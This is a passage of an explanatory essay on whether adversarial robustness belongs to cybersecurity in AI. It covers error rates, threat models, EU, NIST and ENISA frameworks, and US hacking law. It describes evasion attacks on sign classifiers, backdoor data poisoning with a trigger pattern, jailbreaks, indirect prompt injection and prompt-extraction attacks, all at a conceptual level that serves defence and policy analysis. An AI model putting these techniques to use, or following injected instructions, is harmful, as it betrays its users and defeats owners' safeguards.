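# Adversarial robustness and cybersecurity: whether the two can be separated in AI security practice

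## What robustness, adversarial robustness and cybersecurity mean

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when conditions differ from those its makers built it for. Cybersecurity is the protection of digital systems and the people who depend on them. The two overlap in AI, because an AI system can fail by accident or because someone makes it fail. Non-adversarial robustness is robustness to changes that nobody chose in order to cause failure, such as noise, faults or a new source of data. For example, a camera system that reads road signs may misread them when it rains. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs or data that someone has chosen in order to make the system fail, such as a road sign with tape stuck on it so that the camera system misreads it.

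People who work on these failures use the words differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses "robustness" for both accidental problems, like the rain, and attacks, like the tape. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses it for the ability to withstand attacks and leaves accidental flaws out of scope.

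The meaning of "cybersecurity" also varies. Nolte and colleagues write that in computer science it refers to defences against attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is broader. It defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage a system or harm its users, which Nolte and colleagues point out includes accidents. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) use both a narrow scope, which covers protection against attacks, and a broad scope, which adds robustness, accuracy, data quality and several other features.

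### How a trained model goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a function, f, that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For the sign reader, x is an image, stored as a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and f(x) is a label such as "stop". The model learns what a stop sign looks like from examples, not from a rule that someone wrote down. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on correctly labeled images, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The makers then put the model into use, where it processes new, unlabeled images.

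Training determines the model's behaviour on images that resemble the training images. For other images f still returns a label, but no training example has corrected its output there. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new machine produces images in a different format or style, and a model trained on the old ones may misread them even though the patients are no different. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The model can also cause the shift itself. A film recommender, for example, changes what its viewers like, which changes the data it later receives.

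An input can be unfamiliar to a model without looking unfamiliar to a person. Bezombes and colleagues note that machine-learning models have too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, and that small changes in an input can produce large changes in the output. Suppose a toy model takes an image made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). It multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "stop" if the total is above zero. If an image's total is 2, an attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total then falls by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.07, and the answer flips. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the total by about 0.055. The attack therefore moves the total about 55 times as far as the noise does, though both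 changes would be hard to see. Real networks are far more complicated, but the toy model makes it less surprising that a classifier can withstand noise and still fail under an attack of equal size.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Evasion is an attack that uses adversarial examples against a model already in use. Vassilev and colleagues list cases in which such changes made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane.

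### Three error rates

These ideas have exact counterparts. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning the kinds of image the makers had in mind and how often each turns up, and let y be the correct label for x. Let D′ be some other distribution, such as images taken in rain. Let δ be a change to an image, from some set of changes that the attacker is permitted to make. Then a model has three error rates:

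- on ordinary data: P( f(x) ≠ y ), for x drawn from D
- on shifted data: P( f(x) ≠ y ), for x drawn from D′
- under attack: P( some permitted δ makes f(x+δ) ≠ y ), for x drawn from D

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the ordinary error rate the "standard risk" and the error rate under attack the "adversarial risk". It assumes the attacker sees the model and the image before choosing the change δ, so the attacker can tailor δ to each image. An image counts as an error under attack if at least one permitted change makes the model misclassify it.

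An invented example puts numbers on this. The makers of a traffic-sign classifier test it on 1,000 images under each condition:

| Test (invented figures) | Right out of 1,000 | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 950 | 5% |
| Rain | 900 | 10% |
| Clear weather, attacker may alter each image slightly | 400 | 60% |

The attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the 50 images that the model already gets wrong stay wrong, and the error rate under attack can never be lower than the ordinary one. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* calls the gap between the two rates the boundary risk. Here it is 55 percentage points, which represents the 550 images that the model labels correctly until an attacker alters them. This limit doesn't apply to shifts in conditions such as rain. A shift to large, freshly painted signs, for example, might well lower the error rate.

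All three figures describe one model with one set of parameters, and apart from that inequality none of them settles the others. Suppose the makers retrain the classifier with rainy photographs and it now scores 950, 940 and 400. It copes better with rain and is no harder to attack. Or suppose they train it on altered images and it scores 900, 850 and 700, which is a large gain under attack and a loss in both kinds of weather. (These figures are invented too. Whether robustness has to cost accuracy in practice is a live dispute, and Nolte and colleagues cite research on both sides.)

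Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on unaltered test data and its accuracy on altered or shifted data. A smaller gap is better. The original classifier's accuracy drops 5 points in rain and 55 points under attack. However, the gap alone can make a bad model look good. A classifier that got 500 images right in clear weather and 490 in rain would lose only 1 point, but it would get about half the images wrong in either condition, which is too inaccurate for use in a car.

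Measured robustness depends heavily on which changes are "permitted". If an attacker may repaint a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a model that answers "speed limit" is right, and its answer should not count as an error. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) therefore excludes any change that alters the answer of a reference classifier, which can be thought of as a human onlooker. It also treats an image that the model got wrong before any change as an ordinary error. By that count, the attacker in the example is responsible for 550 failures rather than 600.

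*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three existing definitions of a successful attack. Depending on the definition, the model's answer to the altered image must differ from the altered image's correct label, from the model's answer to the original, or from the original's correct label. The formula above uses the third definition, which is equivalent to the first if the permitted changes are too small to turn one sign into another. With larger changes, the definitions can count different attacks as successful, so two laboratories could attack the same classifier and correctly report different figures.

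### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

The score of 400 also depends on who is attacking, so a figure for adversarial robustness means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along these lines. In white-box attacks, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In black-box attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. In the example, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, knows its parameters, and may change every pixel by a small amount. The classifier's score would probably go up if the attacker didn't know the parameters, and down if the attacker could add a large sticker.

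Data poisoning tampers with training data to change what the model f learns, rather than changing the input x as evasion does. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of data poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern such as a small white square to some of the training images. When the attacker later adds the same square to a real image, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The model may still do well on tests in both clear weather and rain, because none of the test images contains the square.

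Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, stretch the formulas further. There is rarely a single correct output to compare with, and an attacker has no need to keep the change small. Two attacks on these models matter most for the question of what counts as security:

- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which it follows as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because their wider use of the term also covers instructions that a user types in.

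With a jailbreak the user is the attacker. With prompt injection the user is often the victim.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have their own way of sorting harm, by three properties that a system ought to keep. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm one of them. Nolte and colleagues take that definition from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, an American public catalogue of known weaknesses in software. Bezombes and colleagues give AI examples for each property:

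- Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. An attacker can send a model a series of carefully chosen inputs and work out from the outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If the model learned from the files of a clinic, that shows who was a patient there.
- Integrity means that data and outputs stay free of unauthorised alteration. Evasion breaks it when a doctored stop sign comes out as a speed limit, and data poisoning breaks it earlier on.
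- Availability means that the system answers when its users need it. A "sponge example" is an input built to make the model compute for as long as possible, and enough of them can shut other users out.

The three error rates cover only part of this scheme. They all measure how often the output is wrong, so the attack rate is a measure of integrity. A classifier that labeled all 1,000 images correctly under attack could still leak its training data or stall on a sponge example. Some researchers extend "adversarial robustness" to include resistance to model theft or training data reconstruction, but the term usually means resistance to evasion. Much ordinary security work, such as keeping intruders off the server that runs the model, doesn't involve the model itself, and Vassilev and colleagues leave that work to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

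Jailbreaks also do not fit neatly into the three classic categories of attack, because a jailbreak need not steal data, corrupt anything belonging to another user or slow the service down. For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, misuse, for attacks that get round the restrictions a system's owner has placed on it.

### How EU product law turns these words into duties

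The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems largely as products, with stricter rules where the risk is greater. An AI system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act, in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement, or if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must meet several requirements, including the "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article names adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

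The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate for a sign reader. As in other EU product law, technical standards supply the detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for such standards, and robustness and cybersecurity are separate items on the list. Following a cited standard is voluntary, but a product that meets one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The standards are running late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the delay in its recitals among the reasons compliance has been a heavier burden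 than expected.

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes two procedures, one that the provider carries out internally and one that involves an outside body. A provider uses the CE marking to declare that a system conforms.

### Four ways to relate the terms

This leaves open where adversarial robustness belongs. There are four main answers, and each implies a different interpretation of the classifier's scores of 900 in rain and 400 under attack.

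- Adversarial robustness is part of cybersecurity. The 400 is a security result, in the same family as a weak password, and the 900 is a matter for whoever looks after ordinary performance. Nolte and colleagues hold this from a technical standpoint.
- Accidents and attacks belong under one concept, whether its name is robustness or a broadly defined cybersecurity. Both scores then go into one assessment of whether the classifier keeps working.
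- The law imposes two duties and divides them by intent. The provider owes resistance to accidents under one heading and resistance to deliberate interference under another, which is how Nolte and colleagues read Article 15.
- Adversarial robustness is first of all a matter of model quality or safety. The 550 images that flip under a slight change reveal a defect in what the model learned, and the defect is there even if no attacker ever turns up.

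Anyone who tests or certifies the classifier needs to pick one, because the choice determines which team must produce the 400, which standard it has to satisfy, and whether a cybersecurity certificate can replace it.

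## The view that adversarial robustness is one part of cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues put this view in a single sentence: "From a technical standpoint, adversarial robustness is one aspect of cybersecurity." They don't argue for it at length, but they count attacks on models among the attacks that cybersecurity research defends against. The American and European agencies that work on AI security reason in much the same way. Their reasoning, put together, has four steps:

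1. Adversarial examples and poisoned data come from someone who wants the system to fail.
2. When such an attack works, it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. Cybersecurity is the work of protecting those properties against opponents, including opponents who change their methods in response to a defence.
4. So the ability to withstand these attacks is part of cybersecurity.

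The attacker is there by definition, so most of the weight falls on the claim about harm, which for evasion means harm to integrity.

### Why a wrong label counts as a breach of integrity

In ordinary computing, a breach of integrity usually means that someone has changed data without permission, for example by editing a bank balance. Evasion doesn't always involve such a change. When tape on a stop sign causes a classifier to mislabel it, the camera has still recorded the sign accurately, and nobody has altered the image file or the classifier's parameters.

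Vassilev and colleagues deal with this by defining integrity in terms of the system's purpose. In their taxonomy, an integrity violation is a deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the adversary wants. The tape is an integrity violation because it keeps the sign reader from recognising stop signs, as it is supposed to do.

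A good reason to count adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity is that adversarial inputs can do the same harm as a break-in. If one attacker breaks into a car's computer and edits the software so that it classifies stop signs as speed limits, and another gets the same result by putting tape on the signs, the passengers are in equal danger. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a blog post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring note that an attacker who wants to change a model's outputs can use adversarial inputs or compromise the underlying system. A team that guards against only one of these routes leaves the other open. Lai and Spring add that attacks specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because attackers already have well-practised ways into ordinary software.

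Evidence also supports the claim about adaptive opponents. Attackers change in response to a defence, whereas rain doesn't change when the sign reader is retrained on rainy photographs. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly tested defences against weak attacks and published them, only for other researchers to break them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Security engineers have long assumed that an opponent may learn how a defence works, and researchers evaluating model defences had to adopt the same assumption before their results were very informative.

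Not all of security's methods apply to machine learning, though. Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that most defences are in use because they seem to work. Randomised smoothing is one partial exception. The system adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer, which can guarantee, for some inputs, that no change below a certain small size will alter the label. The shortage of proofs shows how hard the problem is, but it doesn't put the problem outside security, where many other defences also lack proofs.

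### How ENISA, NIST and CISA apply the view

Bezombes and colleagues classify evasion and poisoning as attacks on integrity in their table of attacks for ENISA, and compare an adversarial example to an optical illusion for the algorithm. They base the table on the premise that "in essence, AI is software", so measures that protect software can also protect AI, with guidance on how to apply them.

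Bezombes and colleagues use data poisoning as their main example. Existing software quality standards already contain measures against data manipulation, but a company that looks up "data poisoning" in one won't find the term. They suggest guidance explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which the existing measures can address at least in part. On this view, much of the gap between AI and security comes from differences in terminology.

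They also describe limits to the premise that AI is software. Some models are too opaque for the usual quality checks. Two widely used management standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, apply to an organisation, whereas the right defences depend on the particular system. In 2023, researchers were still actively studying adversarial examples and how to measure resistance to them, and results from different studies were often not comparable. The premise therefore supports starting with existing security practice, but doesn't show that this practice is enough.

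The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues goes into more detail, and matches each class of attack with the harm it does and what the attacker must control. Some of the main classes for predictive AI, meaning systems such as classifiers, are:

| Attack | Harm | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Integrity | Control of the inputs, or the ability to send queries |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
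| Poisoning that degrades the whole model | Availability | Control of some training data |
| Inputs that use up computing time | Availability | The ability to send queries |
| Working out whose records were in the training data | Privacy | The ability to send queries |
| Tampering with the model's parameters | Integrity or availability | Control of the model |

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where security engineers would usually say "confidentiality". The two agencies agree that poisoning is a security harm, but Vassilev and colleagues classify some of it as an availability harm, while Bezombes and colleagues don't.

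The security framing is most useful in the last column, which defenders can use to decide what to guard. If a backdoor requires control of training data, the makers can restrict who may add to that data. If an attacker without inside knowledge has to find an adversarial example by trial and error, the makers can limit the number of queries, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. These are ordinary security controls, but they don't prevent an attack that uses tape on a stop sign, because the makers of a car can't control who walks up to the sign.

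CISA's staff apply the software premise to testing. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, define red teaming as safety and security evaluation of an AI system by a third party. They place it inside AI testing, and AI testing inside the established practice of software testing. They answer three reasons for thinking that AI needs a separate framework:

- AI can injure people. So can other software. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed several patients in the 1980s because of a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order.
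- AI must cope with situations its makers didn't foresee. So must the software in a car's brakes, which has to work on slick roads and when a pedestrian steps out.
- AI is unpredictable, and a small change in its input can change its behaviour completely. In 2021 the web server NGINX had a flaw that let an attacker take over the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network input.

These comparisons show that neither injury nor sensitivity to small changes is unique to AI. They don't show that the remedies are alike, and Spring and Bawa acknowledge that tools and technical details differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also gives grounds to dispute that adversarial robustness fits entirely within cybersecurity. It treats red teaming as a broader exercise in critical thinking that also examines how an organisation governs a system and whether the assumptions behind its design are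 sound. On that account, part of red teaming falls outside software testing.

### Tricking a system without breaking into it

The most serious difficulty for this view is that an evasion attack may involve no break-in, altered code or stolen password. The difficulty is clear in computer-misuse law, where much depends on whether conduct counts as hacking.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, examine the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Two of its prohibitions matter here. One covers accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. The other covers knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorisation. Calo and colleagues apply the statute to five invented cases and find that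 each could go either way:

| Invented case | Why it might be hacking | Why it might not be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An abuser buys a TV advert with a hidden sound that makes his ex's voice assistant publish her location | The sound transmits a command to her phone | Voice control is an authorised way to use the phone |
| The founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant, and a rival's car crashes | The sign transmits information to the car and endangers the public | Changing what a camera sees is hardly a transmission like malicious code |
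| A shoplifter wears make-up that makes face recognition take her for someone else | She deceives the camera just as the founder deceives the car | She has a right to put make-up on her own face |
| Teenagers teach a credit-scoring model that skateboarders are cautious | They plant a false pattern in the model | The company invited the public to submit examples |
| An employee reconstructs patients' data from a drug-dosing model | He obtains private information that the makers never meant to release | He had permission to query the model |

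In *United States v. Kane*, the defendant found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer, but it didn't extend liability to him because he hadn't circumvented any security protocol. Evasion is often similar, in that the attacker uses the ordinary input to get an output the owner never intended.

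Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, are firmer about a paying user who fools an image-recognition service. They think liability is unlikely under either prohibition, because the user bypasses no access barrier and a wrong answer isn't "damage". The statute defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, but Siva Kumar and colleagues take this to mean such things as corrupting or deleting files. An American court would therefore probably not treat evasion as an impairment of integrity, even though NIST and ENISA consider it a clear violation of integrity.

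Other lawyers read the same words more broadly. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) treats an attack on an autonomous car as transmitting code that damages a computer, and concludes that the statute plausibly covers some evasion and poisoning attacks, depending on how one interprets its language.

Since then, the Supreme Court has narrowed the prohibition on access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the decision means that people with at least some access to a system aren't liable for using it in ways the owner dislikes. That helps the user who sends a strange image to a service he has paid for, but it doesn't settle the stop-sign case, which would more naturally fall under the prohibition on damage. Access was also the deciding issue in a dispute over Perplexity's AI agent, which acts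 on Amazon's website on users' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed against Perplexity, because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

Recent lawsuits over prompts don't isolate the question of whether tricking a model is hacking. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) describes a complaint by OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI platform, that a competitor used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to extract information about how the platform works. The competitor allegedly typed these prompts itself, so they are injection only in the wider sense of the term. OpenEvidence also alleged that the competitor stole credentials and impersonated a medical provider, so OpenEvidence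 could win without a ruling that the prompts alone were hacking. Bloomberg Law reports that in a separate OpenEvidence suit, against its rival Doximity, a federal judge has let computer-fraud claims go forward, but that decision doesn't establish that the claims are true.

### Whether trickery belongs to security anyway

The legal misfit is not a strong objection, because security has never been limited to break-ins. Someone who floods a server with traffic until it stops responding needs no password and alters no code, yet security engineers treat this as a standard attack on availability. American courts have also found violations of the same anti-hacking statute without a break-in. Calo and colleagues describe one case in which the defendant jammed a police and emergency dispatch system with a radio signal, and another in which defendants swamped a business with calls and emails.

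Security has also long dealt with deceptive inputs. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, much as the toy sign reader does with pixels. A spammer can add harmless words until the total falls below the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples for such filters back to 2004, nine years before the work that made them famous in image recognition. Poisoning also appeared early in security, in a 2006 attack on a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a later case in which researchers fooled Cylance, a commercial antivirus product, by appending harmless code from an online game to ransomware. People treat antivirus evasion as part of cybersecurity even though the file arrives through the normal channel.

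Spam filters and antivirus programs are security products, so a critic could object that these examples are too easy. Face recognition is an intermediate case. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by users trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The classifier there controls access, and an intruder gets in by fooling it. A car's sign reader doesn't control access, but an attacker who fools it gains control over what the car does. Protecting a system from that kind of control is a normal aim of security, even when the system isn't a security product.

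Lai and Spring say that AI is a type of software, but they also write that adversarial inputs are "practically different" from two familiar problems, the failure to check inputs properly and the evasion of intrusion-detection systems, "even if they're conceptually similar". A programmer can often write a rule that rejects a malformed input, such as a date with 40 as the day. But a photograph of a stop sign with tape on it is a valid photograph, and no one knows how to write a rule that rejects all the harmful ones. The conceptual similarity is enough to make adversarial robustness part of security, but because of the practical difference, a security team can't treat it as one more item on an existing checklist.

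The law can also separate two questions that the word "hacking" runs together, namely whether the person who tricks a system has committed a computer crime and whether the company that built it should have made it harder to trick. Calo and colleagues want to be careful about the first. If defacing a stop sign is hacking, they ask, how would a court avoid saying the same of a traveller who wears make-up to avoid face recognition at an airport? They also worry about researchers who test real systems, since the statute has no exemption for research. (The risk of prosecution has since fallen. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a Justice Department policy of May 2022 that tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research.)

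On the second question, Calo and colleagues think a company that fails to anticipate tricking is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security in general. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already brings complaints against companies with poor security, could treat weak resistance to known attacks as an unfair practice without deciding that tricking is hacking. This seems right, and it largely answers the legal objection. Anti-hacking law covers conduct that deserves punishment, but a careful company should defend against a wider range of threats. The traveller in the make-up example is an adversary in NIST's sense because she makes the system fail at its intended task, but whether she has done anything wrong is a separate question.

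### Adversarial robustness, or all robustness?

The argument supports the claim that adversarial robustness is part of cybersecurity. It doesn't extend to all robustness, because its four steps begin with an attacker. When the sign reader fails in the rain, nobody intended the failure and nobody will adapt to the repair. The failure can't be an integrity violation under NIST's definition, which requires deliberate interference.

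Classing AI as software doesn't make all its failures security incidents, because software can also fail by accident, as it did in the Therac-25. Spring and Bawa put AI evaluation inside software testing, which covers safety and reliability as well as security. They don't put all of it inside cybersecurity, and they cite a NIST definition of security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts.

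Nolte and colleagues make the same distinction. By that distinction, the classifier's score of 400 under attack is a security result, even if only the people who train the model can improve it. Counting its score of 900 in rain as a cybersecurity result too would require a different premise, such as a definition of cybersecurity that includes accidents.

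## The view that attacks and accidents belong under one concept

EU law contains a definition of cybersecurity that includes accidents, so anyone who wants a single concept for accidents and attacks can call it cybersecurity. The international standard for AI terminology uses robustness as the broad term instead, which would make resistance to attacks one part of it.

### Cybersecurity as the wide concept

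Article 2 of the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines cybersecurity as "the activities necessary to protect network and information systems", their users and anyone else cyber threats affect. It defines a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect those systems or people. A circumstance can arise without an attacker, so the definition also covers accidents, such as when heavy rain makes a car misread stop signs and this adversely affects the people inside.

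Article 51 lists ten objectives for certification schemes under the Act. Two of them protect data against "accidental or unauthorised" events. The first covers storage, processing, access and disclosure, and the second covers destruction, loss, alteration and lack of availability. The second therefore applies both to a clerk who deletes a file by mistake and to an intruder who deletes it on purpose. Another objective is to restore data and services promptly after "a physical or technical incident", whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

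The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 takes the same approach to organisations, such as operators of public communications networks. It adopts the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity and defines a system's security as its ability to withstand, with a stated degree of confidence, "any event" that threatens the confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity of its data or services. Even a "vulnerability" doesn't require an attacker, because it is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a cyber threat can be a mere circumstance.

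Article 21 of the directive, reproduced in Prighter's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, requires an "all-hazards approach" that protects systems and their physical environment. The reason, according to the explanatory recital published online by the law firm Hannes Snellman, is that threats can have different origins; its examples include theft, fire and flood. The required measures include backups and disaster recovery, and a backup is equally useful whether a flood or an intruder destroyed the original.

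Under the wording of Article 2, even non-adversarial robustness can fall under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the AI Act's division by intent. But the rest of the Cybersecurity Act and NIS2 gives weaker support for extending cybersecurity to a model's ordinary mistakes. Fires, floods and accidental deletions destroy data or stop a service. When images from a hospital's new X-ray machine confuse a model, the images are intact and the computer is running, and only the answers are wrong. None of the objectives in Article 51 is about correct answers. NIS2 mentions the integrity of services, so a lawyer could argue that a service giving wrong answers has lost its integrity, but this is very different from the damage done by a fire or flood. The Cybersecurity Act also grades its higher certificates by the skill of the attackers they guard against, not by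 the severity of accidents.

EU cybersecurity law clearly covers some accidents, but it is less clear whether it covers distribution shift. The law's wording may also change, because *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, which the European Commission proposed in January 2026, would repeal the 2019 regulation.

### Robustness as the wide concept

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Those circumstances include attacks as well as natural conditions such as rain, so the definition covers adversarial robustness. The definition matters in Europe because, as Bezombes and colleagues note, the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI planned to base all its work on ISO/IEC terminology.

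Bezombes and colleagues use robustness similarly in a table of requirements from the draft AI Act. Their entry for robustness requires resilience against errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, as well as malicious actions. They comment that cybersecurity, which concerns protection against attacks and recovery from them, is "one of the key aspects" of robustness.

Elsewhere, the same ENISA report describes robustness as part of cybersecurity. It is using "cybersecurity" in a broad sense there, whereas the table uses the narrow sense, protection against attacks. The two descriptions are consistent because robustness includes cybersecurity in the narrow sense and is itself part of cybersecurity in the broad sense. But someone who reads only that "cybersecurity" is a requirement can't tell whether the score in rain is included. Bezombes and colleagues themselves warn that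 without common terminology "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other".

Confidentiality, however, doesn't fit this arrangement. A model that leaks its training data is insecure even in the narrow sense, but it may perform as well as before, which would leave its robustness unchanged under the ISO definition. Robustness and narrow cybersecurity therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

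The better argument for joint treatment is practical. Bezombes and colleagues mostly use the narrow sense, but they think the links to the broad one are too important to ignore, because the same measures often serve both purposes:

- A person who oversees an AI system can notice odd behaviour whether or not an attacker is behind it.
- A check on training data can find a picture of a dog labeled as a wolf, whether someone put it there as sabotage or by mistake.
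- A user who knows a model's normal error rates can notice when they change, which may be a sign of an attack. Bezombes and colleagues expect this to work better against large-scale attacks than against narrowly targeted ones.

They conclude that it would be inefficient, and even counterproductive, for cybersecurity and AI specialists to write separate standards for the same property, and recommend a unified approach.

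### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers developed a joint theory of accidents and attacks before adversarial examples became famous in image recognition. The standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), describes how two fields converged. Specialists in dependability, which is a system's ability to avoid unacceptably frequent or severe failures, realised that they were addressing only part of the problem by leaving out malicious faults. Security specialists, who had concentrated on confidentiality, realised that they needed to pay more attention to integrity and availability.

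The theory describes how things go wrong as a chain with three links:

- A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.
- An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers deviates from correct service.

A fault can be internal or external, and an external fault can enter a system only through an internal one, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. They compare an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. An internal fault can also lie dormant for years until an input activates it. When one component fails, its failure is an external fault for the next component, and the process repeats there.

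Here is the chain for the traffic-sign classifier:

| Link | Tape on a stop sign | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal fault | Training left the model too sensitive to small changes | Training included too few rainy images |
| External fault | Someone puts tape on the sign | Rain blurs the image |
| Error | The model's internal scores favour "speed limit" | The same |
| Failure of the classifier | It outputs "speed limit" | The same |
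| Failure of the car | It doesn't stop | The same |

The two columns are identical from the error onwards. Whether an error becomes a failure depends partly on redundancy, meaning spare parts or information that the system can use to catch or correct the error. Suppose the car checks each label against a map of known stop signs. This check can catch the mistake before the car drives through the junction, whether tape or rain caused it. I think this is the strongest technical reason for analysing attacks and accidents together.

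The theory still distinguishes malicious faults from others. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, whether its cause is natural or human, and whether it affects hardware or software. Malice comes under the viewpoint they call "objective", and an attack in this scheme is a malicious external fault. They use "intent" for whether someone who meant no harm made a deliberate decision or a slip. Eight two-way distinctions would give 256 combinations, but many are impossible because, for example, a natural fault such as a lightning strike has no objective. They identify 31 combinations as likely.

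Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. This definition covers both rain and tape, but it doesn't obviously cover every attack on AI. They class Trojan horses and trapdoors as malicious faults that arise during development, and a backdoor that an attacker plants through the training data looks like the same kind of fault. It is already inside the model when the white square, an external input, triggers it. Under this definition, some defences against data poisoning would count as security but not as robustness.

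### Whether the concept is too broad to use

The main objection is that a concept covering every failure doesn't help anyone decide what to test or who is responsible. No sign reader can meet the standard of "under any circumstances" taken literally, because enough mud on the lens will block any camera. Someone has to decide which circumstances count, and the definition includes no criteria for doing so.

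In *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) define cybersecurity as freedom from adversarial failures, and safety as freedom from accidents or losses. They acknowledge other definitions of cybersecurity, but choose this one because it is narrow and focuses on limiting the damage when a defence against attack fails. With this definition, a security engineer at least knows which failures to look for. However, they note that a successful attack can also cause a safety failure.

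Supporters of a single concept can reply that one risk analysis can have separate parts. Avižienis and colleagues already require a specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be for specified classes of faults in a given environment. The makers of a classifier, for example, could set a maximum error rate for each class of fault and pass the classifier only if it stays within every limit.

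The invented classifier from earlier shows why the limits need to be separate. The table compares the original with the version that its makers retrained on altered images, using limits that are also invented:

| Condition | Limit | Original | Retrained on altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 6% | 5% | 10% |
| Rain | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Under attack | 40% | 60% | 30% |
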